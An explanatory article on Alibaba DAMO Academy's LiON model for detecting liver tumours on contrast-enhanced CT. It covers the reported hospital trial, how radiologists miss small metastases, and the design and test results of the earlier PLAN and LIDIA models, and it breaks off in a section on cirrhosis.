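# The Chinese AI model that found 15 missed liver cancers in two months: the DAMO LiON study and its evidence

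## What was reported, and why small liver tumours are missed on CT

LiON, short for Liver DiagnOsis Network, is an AI model that reads CT scans of the liver and estimates whether they show cancer. In a two-month trial at a hospital in north-east China, it read the scans of 10,333 patients alongside the hospital's radiologists. The double reading revealed 51 lesions (patches of abnormal tissue) that the radiologists had missed, of which 15 were malignant.

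The trial ran from 1 September to 7 November 2025, according to the copy of its registration on the trial-listing site DecenTrialz. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, published in the journal *Nature Medicine* on 19 August 2026. The company behind the model announced them on 24 August, and the technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng, 凤凰网科技 (2026), carried the announcement the same day in *阿里巴巴达摩院推出肝癌AI模型*. The next day, Zhao Guangli, 赵 (2026), gave a fuller account in the newspaper China Science Daily, *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊*. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) published a shorter English version that evening, *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases*.

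DAMO LiON comes from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, which has worked on medical AI since its founding in 2017. Its main partner was Shengjing Hospital of China Medical University, in Shenyang, where the trial took place. DAMO's earlier cancer models, PANDA for the pancreas, GRAPE for the stomach and COCA for the bowel, screen for tumours on plain CT scans. LiON works on contrast-enhanced CT, a scan taken after dye is injected into a vein, so it is used on patients whose doctors already had some reason to order a detailed scan.

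### Tumours that start in the liver and tumours that arrive there

Primary liver cancer starts in the liver. The most common type is hepatocellular carcinoma, which grows from hepatocytes, the liver's main working cells (China Daily, *New tool helps predict liver cancer recurrence*, 2025). The next most common, intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, starts in the bile ducts inside the liver.

A liver metastasis is a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Bowel cancer is particularly likely to spread to the liver because blood from the bowel passes through it on the way back to the heart. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, cite a figure of 25% to 50% of bowel-cancer patients developing liver metastases during follow-up. These metastases are still bowel cancer, and doctors choose drugs for them on that basis.

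Primary liver cancers and liver metastases are both malignant, and Zhang and colleagues describe the 15 tumours only as "malignant" in their abstract. Xinhua used "liver cancer" in its headline but reported 15 liver metastases in the text. The business outlet Caixin (财新网) did much the same in *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* ("How to diagnose early liver cancer with AI assistance", 2026). By these accounts, all the "liver cancer" in the headlines had spread to the liver from elsewhere in the body.

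Small liver tumours are hard to identify on CT in large part because most lumps in a liver are harmless. A cyst is a pocket of fluid, a haemangioma is a tangle of widened blood vessels, and focal nodular hyperplasia is an overgrowth of ordinary liver cells around an abnormal artery. None of these is cancer, and few need treatment. They are also common. Yoon and colleagues studied scans from 277 people with bowel cancer and found 989 liver lesions in 212 of them. Of these lesions, 593 were cysts, 58 were haemangiomas and 324 were metastases. The median lesion was 6 mm across. A small dark spot in one of these patients was more likely to be a cyst than a cancer.

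### What the dye shows

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into a stack of greyscale cross-sections. Denser tissue looks brighter, but most liver tumours have nearly the same density as the tissue around them. Hospitals therefore inject an iodine-based dye that blocks X-rays and brightens whatever the blood carries it to. The scanner then runs again at set times, and each scan is called a phase.

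The non-contrast phase comes before the injection. The arterial phase follows at about 35 seconds, when the dye has arrived through the arteries, and the venous phase at about 70 to 80 seconds. The delayed phase usually comes three to five minutes after the injection, when most of the dye has left the large vessels. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022) gives the arterial timing, from a Dresden hospital's protocol, and the venous timing is from Yoon and colleagues in Seoul.

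The timing is useful because the liver has two blood supplies. Roughly a quarter of its blood comes from the hepatic artery, which brings the dye early. The rest comes through the portal vein, where the dye arrives later, after passing through the gut. A hepatocellular carcinoma gets most of its blood from the artery, so it brightens while the healthy liver is still dim. Half a minute later the healthy liver has brightened too and the tumour is already losing its dye, a change that radiologists call washout. Many metastases have a poor blood supply and stay dark while the liver brightens around them. Other types of lesion show different patterns.

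| Lesion | Arterial phase | Venous phase | Delayed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | Brighter than the liver | Fading | Darker than the liver, often with a bright rim |
| Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma | Bright rim, dark centre | Centre starts to brighten | Centre brighter still, as dye seeps into scar tissue |
| Metastasis from bowel cancer | Dark, sometimes with a thin bright rim | Dark against a bright liver | Less distinct |
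| Cyst | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Haemangioma | Bright knots at the edge | Brightness spreads inwards | Mostly or wholly filled in |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia | Evenly bright | Much like the liver | Much like the liver, sometimes with a bright central scar |

Many lesions depart from these typical patterns. Metastases from kidney cancer or from hormone-producing tumours, for instance, often have a rich arterial supply and can be bright in the arterial phase but nearly invisible in the venous phase. A radiologist with only one phase therefore has to guess at much of the information in the table. The LiON trial admitted only patients with at least the non-contrast, arterial and venous phases, according to DecenTrialz; the delayed phase was optional.

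Liver metastases are harder to find on CT scans taken without dye. In *Is Non-Contrast CT Adequate for the Evaluation of Hepatic Metastasis*, two radiologists looked for 95 metastases on such scans. One found 53% and the other 57%, although the average tumour was more than 2 cm across. With dye, metastases show up as dark areas in the venous phase, and *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* reports an average detection rate of 80%. The two studies involved different patients and readers, so comparing their rates gives only a rough estimate of how much the dye helps.

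*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using scans of the same patients in all four phases from hospitals in Egypt and China. When radiologists could use all four phases, they outlined 24% to 45% more lesion volume, depending on the hospital, than on the non-contrast scan alone. Two radiologists worked independently on 16 of the cases. On the non-contrast scans, one missed two thirds of the lesions that the other had marked.

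### How to score a reader

Studies of missed tumours, and of software meant to catch them, use a few standard measures. Suppose 10,000 patients have a scan and 1,000 (10%) have cancer. A test flags some of the patients as suspicious.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom it leaves unflagged. If both are 90%, the results come out like this:

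| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No cancer | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

The test misses 100 cancers. It also raises 900 false alarms, as many as the cancers it finds, because 10% of the 9,000 patients without cancer is the same number as 90% of the 1,000 with it. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have cancer, here 900 out of 1,800, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have cancer, here 8,100 out of 8,200, or just under 99%.

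Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. If only 1% of the 10,000 had cancer, the same test would give 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

Software such as LiON usually gives each patient a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a patient is flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve, the AUC, summarises the trade-off in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC does not depend on how common cancer is, it is good for comparing models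 but rather poor for predicting how many false alarms a hospital will have to deal with.

All these numbers also depend on the unit of counting and the reference standard. If a patient has five metastases and the radiologist finds four, sensitivity is 80% per lesion but 100% per patient. The reference standard is the procedure used to determine who had cancer. A tumour that nobody confirms cannot count as a miss, so a study with a weak reference standard will tend to overstate radiologists' sensitivity.

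### How often radiologists miss liver metastases

Radiologists miss small liver metastases more often than large ones. Yoon and colleagues gave the scans of their 277 bowel-cancer patients to six radiologists at different career stages and asked them to mark every lesion. Without AI, the six found 89% of metastases measuring 10 mm or more, 48% of those between 5 and 9 mm, and 33% of those under 5 mm, or about 72% overall. In a separate session, they reported only lesions they suspected were metastases, which is closer to what hospitals want from them, and found 62.5%.

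This retrospective study used scans taken at a single hospital from 2008 to 2011 and was funded by the maker of the AI software it tested. The readers had only the venous phase, but they knew that every patient had bowel cancer and that they were looking for metastases. A radiologist in routine practice has more phases and the patient's older scans, but is much less certain what to look for. It is therefore hard to tell whether the real miss rate is higher or lower than 28%.

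The miss rate may well be higher for some groups. In *Diagnostic performance of gadoxetic acid–enhanced liver MRI versus multidetector CT*, three readers searched for 512 metastases in 128 bowel-cancer patients and found 72% to 75% on CT. None of these tumours was smaller than 12 mm, and the median was 28 mm, so judging by the Seoul figures, the readers should have found many more. One likely reason they didn't is that pathologists had confirmed the tumours in surgically removed tissue, which also reveals tumours that barely show on CT. On magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with a liver-specific dye, the same readers found roughly 90% to 96%.

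One drawback of reading tests like these is that the researchers pick the scans. Another approach is to look back through a hospital's records. *Imaging Characteristics of Liver Metastases Overlooked at Contrast-Enhanced CT* (2019) started from the records of 746 patients with metastases from bowel, breast, stomach or lung cancer and went back to earlier contrast-enhanced scans where they existed. The final analysis covered 137 metastases, of which 68 were already visible on an earlier scan but had gone unreported. The researchers selected the 137 lesions to compare missed tumours with the rest, and the count leaves out all the scans on which radiologists had nothing to miss, so 68 out of 137 is not a miss rate.

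The figure for routine work as a whole is much smaller. *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched 34 months of one institution's reports for phrases radiologists use when a finding was already visible on an earlier scan. Such phrases appeared in 713 of 81,899 CT examinations (0.87%). That figure covers all organs and all types of abnormality, and a little over a third of the findings (across all types of scan) were in the abdomen. It is also close to a minimum, because a miss is counted only if the patient returns for another scan and the next radiologist both checks the old one and writes down what it shows.

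A radiologist may overlook a quarter or more of the metastases in a test where many scans contain them, yet fewer than 1% of CT reports mention an earlier miss. Both figures can be true because most people who have a CT scan have no metastasis to overlook.

### Why they miss them

According to 赵, DAMO's engineers describe the tumours LiON caught as small, faint and oddly placed, with an average diameter of about 1 cm. Research supports each part of that description.

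A tumour 1 cm across takes up about half a cubic centimetre, roughly one three-thousandth of an adult liver. On the 3 to 5 mm slices that the Seoul hospital used, it appears on only two or three images. Thinner slices show it on more images, but they also give the radiologist far more to scroll through. The scans in *TriALS*, with slices of about 1 mm, averaged between 240 and 578 slices depending on the hospital. At the edge of a small tumour, one pixel can contain both tumour and healthy liver, and the scanner records the average of the two, which blurs the tumours that already have the least contrast with the liver around them.

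Liver tumours often have low contrast with the tissue around them. *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* lists this among the reasons why AI for the liver has lagged behind AI for the chest, where a solid nodule sits in dark, air-filled lung. In the 2019 study of overlooked metastases, the missed ones had an average contrast-to-noise ratio of 2.65, against 3.90 for the others. Fatty liver reduces the contrast further, because fat lowers the liver's density and darkens it towards the grey of the metastases. The odds of a fatty liver were more than six times as high among the missed lesions as among the others. Cirrhosis, the scarring that often precedes hepatocellular carcinoma, also makes tumours harder to identify, because it fills the liver with benign nodules and disturbs the blood flow on which the dye patterns depend.

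Position matters too. In the same study, the odds of lying just under the liver's surface were about 3.4 times as high for missed metastases as for detected ones. Hsieh, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Peripheral liver metastases are more frequently missed than central metastases*, found the same tendency in a controlled setting, where 25 radiologists read 40 scans containing 91 metastases chosen because they were hard to see. The researchers multiplied each tumour's diameter by its contrast to measure how conspicuous it was. The share of radiologists who found a tumour rose by 6.9% with each one-standard-deviation increase in this index, and by 5.5% with each one-standard-deviation increase in distance from the liver's edge. These effects are fairly modest and leave many of the misses unexplained.

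Some of the rest depends on the radiologist. Hsieh, Cook and colleagues tracked the radiologists' eyes during the same set of readings (*Understanding Reader Variability*, 2023). In 71% of the misses, the radiologist's gaze had rested on the metastasis for at least half a second, and in 40% for two seconds or more. These radiologists looked at the tumour but either did not notice it or took it for something harmless.

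Radiologists distinguish search errors, where the reader never looks at the tumour, from classification errors, where the reader looks at it but misjudges it. Classification errors seem harder to reduce. Health Imaging's *Targeted training reduces certain radiologist errors when reading contrast-enhanced CT* describes a teaching programme at the Mayo Clinic, in the United States, that reduced search errors for metastases, while classification errors persisted. Experience only partly prevents misses. Hsieh, Inoue and colleagues (2022) grouped metastases by who had missed them and found that several readers, including liver and abdominal specialists, had missed a group with an unusual appearance. Software that draws a box around a spot helps a radiologist who never looked there, but one who looked and thought it was a cyst needs a reason to reconsider.

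赵 and Xinhua both mention that a known tumour elsewhere can also hold doctors' attention, so that they miss a tiny liver metastasis. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for this tendency to look less hard after finding one abnormality, usually the main tumour. Schön and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for their own results. Three radiologists read scans of 84 people, 64 of whom had cancer. Without any clinical information, they found 73% of the main tumours but under half of the blood-borne metastases, counting those in all organs. This result is consistent with satisfaction of search but doesn't test it, since metastases are also smaller and fainter than the tumours they come from.

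The same experiment suggests that knowing the patient's history may help. When the radiologists read the scans again three months later with that history, they found 60% of those metastases, though the numbers were so small that the gain could be due to chance. The 2019 study of overlooked metastases is consistent with this. Its largest odds ratio, about nine, was for scans that doctors had ordered for some reason other than to look for tumours. The study examined each factor separately, so some of these effects may overlap. Still, scans ordered for kidney stones or an infection seem like good candidates for a second reading.

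Some liver tumours can't be found on a scan even by a radiologist who knows roughly where they are. When surgeons replace a diseased liver, pathologists can slice up the old one and count the tumours that imaging missed. *Accuracy of cross-sectional imaging in predicting tumor viability* did this for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma and put the incidence of missed tumours at 28%, within the 20% to 33% range of earlier reports. One of the radiologists then reviewed the old scans, knowing from the pathology which part of the liver each tumour had been in, and found only 24% of them. These had been missed because they were at the very top or bottom of the liver, because the liver was widely scarred, or because the arterial phase was taken a little too early or too late. DAMO has built its cancer models on the idea that software can detect differences too slight for the eye. They may be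 able to find some of the other 76%, but a patient whose tumour left no trace on the scan needs a different scan.

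## How the software finds and classifies a liver tumour

The abstract of the LiON paper and the press coverage describe only in general terms how the model works. Zhang and colleagues trained LiON on 6,443 patients. In the abstract, they describe "flexible multiphase processing", meaning that LiON accepts different combinations of CT phases, and "clinical data integration", but they do not specify which clinical data it uses. A history of cancer would be an obvious candidate, since a dark spot in the liver is more worrying in someone who has had bowel cancer.

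赵, who reports remarks by the DAMO algorithm specialist Ke Yan (闫轲), writes that LiON's network relates a lesion to the whole liver while preserving local texture and borders, which is supposed to help with livers that are fatty, cirrhotic or altered by surgery. The network also combines the phases iteratively and picks up pixel-level differences between them, to catch small tumours that show only briefly as the dye passes through.

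That is too little to explain how the software works, but the same team has published detailed accounts of two earlier designs, PLAN in 2023 and LIDIA in 2024. The inference that LiON descends from them rests on shared authors and similar descriptions, particularly of combining the phases. Yan is the first author of the PLAN paper and the last author of the LIDIA paper. Xiaoming Zhang, the first author of the LiON paper, was a corresponding author for LIDIA, and Chunli Li worked on all three. But neither the abstract nor the press coverage says that LiON reuses either design, so the results below belong to PLAN and LIDIA and may be quite different from LiON's.

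### Preparing the scan

*Liver Tumor Screening and Diagnosis in CT with Pixel-Lesion-Patient Network* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduced PLAN, a neural network that makes predictions for each pixel, each lesion and the patient as a whole. A neural network is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer for each example and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

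Suppose a patient has a single metastasis 1 cm across, about the average size of the tumours in the LiON trial. The patient breathes between phases, so the liver moves, and a pixel that shows tumour in the venous phase may show healthy liver in the arterial phase. A program called DEEDS warps the non-contrast and arterial scans to line up with the venous one. The software then resamples all three to pixels of 0.7 by 0.7 mm on slices 5 mm thick. The metastasis is now about 14 pixels wide and two slices deep, or roughly 210 pixels in total.

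Next, the software crops the scan to the region around the liver. It does this with nnU-Net, a widely used network for outlining organs and tumours. Yan and colleagues trained nnU-Net on public scans to outline the liver and nearby structures, including the gallbladder, spleen, stomach and pancreas. They also trained PLAN itself to outline these organs, to help it tell them apart from tumours. The gallbladder, for example, is a bag of fluid next to the liver and can look a lot like a cyst.

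Finally, the software combines the three phases into one image with three channels, as a colour photograph combines red, green and blue. Each pixel now has three brightness values, one for each phase. For a typical metastasis from bowel cancer, the third value, from the venous phase, is well below that of the surrounding liver.

### From pixels to lesions to the patient

PLAN first turns the three values at each pixel into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. It uses convolutions, which compute a new value for each pixel from the values of its neighbours. After many layers of convolutions, the embedding reflects the texture and edges around a pixel as well as its brightness.

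The pixel branch uses the embeddings to label each pixel as a type of tumour, an organ or background. If it labels most of the 210 pixels of the metastasis as tumour, the software joins neighbouring tumour pixels into a single candidate lesion and averages their embeddings. The resulting list of 64 numbers, called an anchor query, gives the next branch a rough description of a possible tumour.

The lesion branch is a transformer, a type of network that compares many items with one another and passes information between them. It starts with the anchor queries plus 20 others that aren't tied to any candidate, which may pick up lesions that the pixel branch missed. In cross-attention, the branch compares each query with image features from different parts of the scan and updates the query with the features that match best. In self-attention, it compares the queries with one another. This helps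 because metastases and cysts often occur in groups, so the other lesions in a liver give some evidence about what a doubtful one is.

Each query produces two outputs. One is a set of probabilities for eight types of tumour and a ninth option, "no object". The other is a mask, an outline of the lesion, which the software makes by multiplying the query by the embedding of every pixel. Pixels that closely match the query fall inside the outline. If the software has worked correctly, one query outlines the metastasis and gives "metastasis" the highest probability, while most of the others are classified as "no object".

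The network classifies each lesion as a whole, whereas one that only labels pixels can label half of a tumour as a metastasis and the other half as a cyst.

The patient branch uses the whole cropped image to make 11 yes-or-no predictions: whether there is any tumour, any benign tumour, any malignant tumour, and each of the eight types. Most of these could be derived from the lesion branch's findings, but Yan and colleagues added a separate branch because some of the evidence lies outside the tumour. For example, hepatocellular carcinoma often occurs in a cirrhotic liver, and cholangiocarcinoma can widen the bile ducts. A lone 1 cm metastasis may leave no such signs, and its 210 pixels probably have little effect on the branch's features, which are averaged over the whole image.

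### How the team trained it

The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss. PLAN's is a weighted sum of five errors:

$$L = 2L_{\text{pixel}} + 2L_{\text{type}} + 5L_{\text{mask}} + L_{\text{patient}} + 0.1L_{\text{consistency}}$$

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{pixel}}$ | Wrong pixel labels in the pixel branch |
| $L_{\text{type}}$ | The wrong tumour type for a lesion |
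| $L_{\text{mask}}$ | A poor outline of a lesion |
| $L_{\text{patient}}$ | Wrong answers to the 11 questions about the patient |
| $L_{\text{consistency}}$ | Disagreement between the lesion and patient branches |

The first four terms use cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability and grows steeply when the network is confident and wrong. The pixel and mask terms also use a measure based on the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined size. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Dice is useful for small tumours because it does not count correctly labelled background pixels. A network that labelled every pixel as healthy would be right about nearly all of them but have a Dice score of 0.

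Before calculating the two lesion terms, the software pairs each real tumour with one query. The correct answer for every unpaired query is "no object".

The mask term works poorly for small lesions. To save memory, the software checks each outline at 12,544 sampled pixels instead of the whole image. PLAN trains on blocks of 256 by 256 pixels and 24 slices. Each block has nearly 1.6 million pixels, and a 1 cm metastasis fills about one in 7,400 of them, so a purely random sample would include fewer than two of its pixels on average. The original method favours informative pixels over random ones, but Yan and colleagues found that it still hardly ever picked any from very small tumours, so the network learned little about them. To fix this, they added three extra pixels from inside each lesion.

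The consistency term deals with contradictions between the branches. For each tumour type, the software takes the highest probability that any query has given it and compares this with the patient branch's probability:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert \tilde{\mathbf{p}} - \tilde{\mathbf{c}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}$ is the list of eight probabilities from the patient branch and $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$ is the list of highest probabilities from the lesion branch. If a query gives metastasis a probability of 0.8 but the patient branch gives the chance of any metastasis as 0.3, the difference is 0.5 and its square, 0.25, goes into the loss. Training pushes the two probabilities closer together, but only gently, because this term has a weight of 0.1.

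Yan and colleagues measured what these additions contributed by removing them one at a time and retesting the network on non-contrast scans. Without the extra tumour pixels, the share of lesions it found (its recall) fell from 81.9% to 75.1%, while the share of its marks that were real lesions (its precision) rose from 80.1% to 86.6%. The extra pixels therefore help the network find more tumours but also cause more false alarms. Removing the anchor queries cut recall to 78.1%. Removing the consistency term made the least difference, lowering recall to 80.7% and sensitivity per patient from 95.0% to 93.9%, a drop equal to about two of the 198 tumour patients in the test.

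### What PLAN could and could not find

The team collected scans from 939 patients with liver tumours and 810 people without them. A radiologist with ten years' experience outlined 4,010 tumours and recorded the type of each, using pathology reports and, where necessary, MRI. These records gave PLAN better information than the CT scans alone, but if the radiologist couldn't outline a tumour and no other record mentioned it, it would have counted as healthy liver.

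The people without tumours had only non-contrast scans, so Yan and colleagues trained two separate networks. They tested the non-contrast network on 500 people. It flagged 95.0% of the patients with tumours and cleared 97.5% of the people with entirely normal scans. Among 100 harder tumour-free cases, with fatty liver, hepatitis or poor image quality, it cleared 94.0%.

The contrast-enhanced network is more closely related to LiON. The team trained it on 641 patients and tested it on 200, all of whom had tumours. Its recall was 89.0% and its precision 92.2%, and it named the right type for 85.9% of the lesions it found. These are good figures, but recall depended heavily on lesion size. The table compares PLAN with nnU-Net and with Mask2Former, the general-purpose transformer the team developed PLAN from.

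| Radius of lesion | Diameter | PLAN | nnU-Net | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | Under 10 mm | 25.6% | 22.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 to 10 mm | 10 to 20 mm | 74.9% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| 10 to 20 mm | 20 to 40 mm | 94.6% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| Over 20 mm | Over 40 mm | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.4% |

PLAN's recall fell from about three quarters to one quarter once a lesion's radius dropped below 5 mm, which is a diameter of 1 cm. The team left out lesions with a radius below 3 mm, so the smallest group covered lesions between 6 and 10 mm across, and PLAN missed about three quarters of them. That range must include many of the tumours LiON caught if their average diameter was about 1 cm.

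The scoring was also lenient, since a lesion counted as found if the predicted outline had a Dice score above 0.2 with the true one. For comparison, the six radiologists in the Seoul study found 48% of metastases between 5 and 9 mm. The patients, lesion types and scoring rules were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the 2023 design was better than radiologists at finding very small tumours.

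PLAN's elaborate architecture didn't help much with small lesions either. On the smallest ones, it did much better than Mask2Former, presumably partly because of the extra tumour pixels, but it was only about three percentage points ahead of nnU-Net. In the next size group, it was slightly behind nnU-Net. Its advantage was mainly in classifying lesions and patients.

Small size is mainly a problem for metastases. Three quarters of the 1,351 metastases in the collection had a radius under 10 mm, compared with about a quarter of the hepatocellular carcinomas. On contrast-enhanced scans, PLAN found 72.8% of metastases and 89.5% of hepatocellular carcinomas. If LiON is good at finding metastases of about 1 cm, it is a large improvement on PLAN, which may be partly because it was trained on ten times as many patients.

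Per-patient scores can easily hide this weakness. *A Cascaded Approach for ultraly High Performance Lesion Detection* (2023), a related project whose labelling tool the PLAN team used, reported 99.2% sensitivity and 97.1% specificity for malignancy on contrast-enhanced CT in a test on 331 patients. But a patient with one large metastasis and four tiny ones counts as a success even if the software finds only the large one.

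Yan and colleagues also compared PLAN with two radiologists on 250 new cases, 150 with tumours and 100 without. The radiologists had no time limit. They first read the non-contrast scans and classed each person as normal, benign or malignant. They then used the contrast-enhanced scans to name the type of tumour.

| | PLAN | Senior radiologist (16 years) | Junior radiologist (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
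| Sensitivity | 96.7% | 94.1% | 85.5% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Normal, benign or malignant | 91.3% | 90.8% | 72.0% |
| Correct choice among eight types | 75.6% | 75.6% | 40.5% |

PLAN was about as good as the senior radiologist and much better than the junior one. But there was only one radiologist at each level, so the effect of experience can't be separated from individual ability. The cases were also easier than those in a hospital, because the tumour-free people were completely healthy and the study left out patients with more than one type of tumour. It would have excluded a patient with three cysts and one small metastasis, for example, although a radiologist might well miss something in such a patient.

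### Why a model should handle any set of phases

PLAN's contrast-enhanced network needs exactly three phases, which hospitals don't always supply. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes three common situations. A patient with a suspected liver tumour usually has all four phases, one with general abdominal complaints may have only the non-contrast and venous phases, and one who can't tolerate the dye has only the non-contrast scan. Four phases allow 15 combinations, and a hospital would probably not want to maintain a separate model for each.

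Neither of the two usual ways to combine phases handles missing phases well. *SDR-Former* (Lou, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a study of another liver model, describes their drawbacks. Stacking the phases as channels, as PLAN does, takes little computing power, but mixing them so early can blur what is distinctive about each. Running a separate network for each phase preserves more detail but takes much more computing power and is awkward to adapt when the number of phases changes.

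Cheng and colleagues built a detector for hepatocellular carcinoma that first processes each phase separately, using mostly the same weights for each. It then calculates the mean and variance of the resulting features across the available phases. Both can be calculated for any number of phases, so the later layers always receive input of the same form. The variance measures how much a spot changes between phases. A cyst, which stays dark throughout, should have a low variance, while a tumour that brightens and then fades should have a higher one. During training, the team fed the network random combinations of phases so that it learned to work with all 15 combinations.

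The researchers trained the detector on 771 scans and tested it on 164 patients with untreated hepatocellular carcinoma and 206 controls. They compared it with three conventional detectors, each built for one set of phases. The figures below show the share of tumours each detector found at one false alarm per eight scans.

| Phases available | Flexible detector | Detector built for those phases |
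|---|---|---|
| Non-contrast only | 61.5% | 51.3% |
| Non-contrast and venous | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| All four | 80.5% | 73.6% |

The flexible detector did better in every case, perhaps because the random combinations gave it more varied training. In a separate per-patient analysis, however, the advantage was statistically significant only for the non-contrast and venous pair. The test used scans from a single hospital in Taiwan, and the researchers imitated the simpler examinations by deleting phases from complete ones. A real abdominal scan may use a different dose or timing of dye.

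Every detector in the table found less with two phases than with four. The LiON trial largely avoided this problem because its registration made only the delayed phase optional. The trial did not test how well LiON works with fewer phases.

### LIDIA and step-by-step fusion

LIDIA uses the same set of phases as the LiON trial. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LIDIA* that many liver tumours are found on abdominal scans that were not taken to examine the liver and so have no delayed phase. Most earlier models ignored that phase, even when a patient's scan included it.

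LIDIA combines the phases in the order in which the scanner takes them. It begins with features from the non-contrast scan, joins them to features from the arterial scan, and passes both through a convolutional layer to produce a new, combined set. It then does the same with the venous scan and, if there is one, the delayed scan:

$$h^{\text{fuse}}_{k+1} = F_{\text{conv}}\big(\text{concat}(h^{\text{fuse}}_k, h)\big)$$

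Here, $h^{\text{fuse}}_k$ is the combined result so far, $h$ holds the features of the next phase, "concat" means placing the two side by side, and $F_{\text{conv}}$ is the convolutional layer. If there is no delayed phase, the process stops one step earlier.

The order of the phases could matter, and a mean and a variance don't preserve it. A lesion that goes from bright to dark can have the same average brightness and variance as one that goes from dark to bright, yet the first pattern suggests hepatocellular carcinoma and the second a haemangioma or a cholangiocarcinoma. Step-by-step fusion keeps the order. 赵 describes LiON as iteratively fusing different phase combinations, which closely matches this part of LIDIA.

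Huang and colleagues also changed how the software reaches a result for the patient. They judged that PLAN's patient branch was prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training cases that don't hold for new patients. LIDIA instead takes the highest probability for each tumour type at any single point inside the liver. Under this rule, called LiverMax, a 1 cm metastasis can count as much as a 10 cm one if the network gives both the same probability, whereas measuring the total size of the predicted tumours tends to neglect small ones. But one false detection with a high probability, anywhere in the liver, is enough to flag a healthy patient.

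The team also changed how the software is trained to classify rare tumours. More than 20 rare types, which have little in common, share one class called "others". Training pulls the embeddings of each common type together and pushes different types apart. It pushes the rare types away from the common ones but doesn't pull them towards one another.

The dataset contained 1,921 patients and 8,138 lesions, and two thirds of the patients had a delayed-phase scan. On the 318 test patients, LIDIA's AUC averaged 0.936 over eight types of lesion, compared with 0.905 for PLAN. On 828 patients from outside the original dataset, it averaged 0.893. LIDIA was better than PLAN at diagnosing patients but no better at finding individual lesions. Huang and colleagues report a sensitivity per lesion of 86.6% for LIDIA and 88.6% for PLAN.

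Most of that progress came from LiverMax. When the team added the components one by one, LiverMax raised the average AUC from 0.841 to 0.919, and step-by-step fusion then raised it only to 0.925. Adding the fusion lowered the AUC for metastases from 0.947 to 0.940. In a separate comparison, step-by-step fusion averaged 0.838 and the mean-and-variance method 0.823, but both scored 0.899 on metastases. These results give only weak support to the idea that step-by-step fusion is what helps LiON find overlooked metastases. They don't rule it out, because a per-patient AUC is a poor measure of how well a model finds small, faint tumours, and LiON's version of the fusion may differ from the one tested.

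MICCAI, the conference that published LIDIA, also published the paper's peer reviews. One reviewer first recommended rejection, mainly for lack of novelty and of comparisons with other methods, but changed this to a weak acceptance after the team replied. Another noticed that every patient in the study had a tumour and asked whether the model was meant only for people with a known abnormality. The team answered that LIDIA could also handle tumour-free scans without changes to its structure, if the training set included some.

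That condition is important for a second reader of routine hospital scans because many of the patients have no liver tumour, and a model trained only on livers with tumours may raise far too many false alarms. The abstract does not report how many of LiON's 6,443 training patients were tumour-free.

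## Tests on stored scans, by the model alone and with radiologists

Before the hospital trial, LiON's developers tested it on stored scans from patients whose diagnoses were already known. Retrospective tests like this take up no patients' time, so the samples can be large. Zhang and colleagues validated LiON on 22,251 patients, some from several hospitals and some from "real-world cohorts", which usually means patients included with little selection.

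LiON's AUC for malignancy was 0.975 (95% confidence interval 0.971 to 0.979). It was 0.971 (0.952 to 0.985) among patients with fatty liver and 0.924 (0.901 to 0.946) among those with cirrhosis. Given one random patient with cancer and one without, LiON would give the patient without cancer the higher score about one time in 40 overall, and about one time in 13 if both had cirrhosis.

The fatty-liver figure is encouraging, because fat in the liver seems to make metastases harder for radiologists to see. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they reflect only random variation in which patients were sampled, and would be just as narrow if the cases were too easy. The abstract does not make clear whether the AUC of 0.975 covers all 22,251 patients, and it gives no separate AUC for the real-world cohorts.

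### Why cirrhosis lowers accuracy

In cirrhosis, liver cells die and regrow between bands of scar, forming round lumps called regenerative nodules. Some of these turn into dysplastic nodules, whose cells look abnormal but are not yet cancer, and some dysplastic nodules turn into hepatocellular carcinoma. During these changes, a nodule gradually loses its blood supply from the portal vein and grows new arteries. The early brightening and later fading used to identify hepatocellular carcinoma therefore develop gradually. An early cancer may not show them yet, while a dysplastic nodule may already show some.

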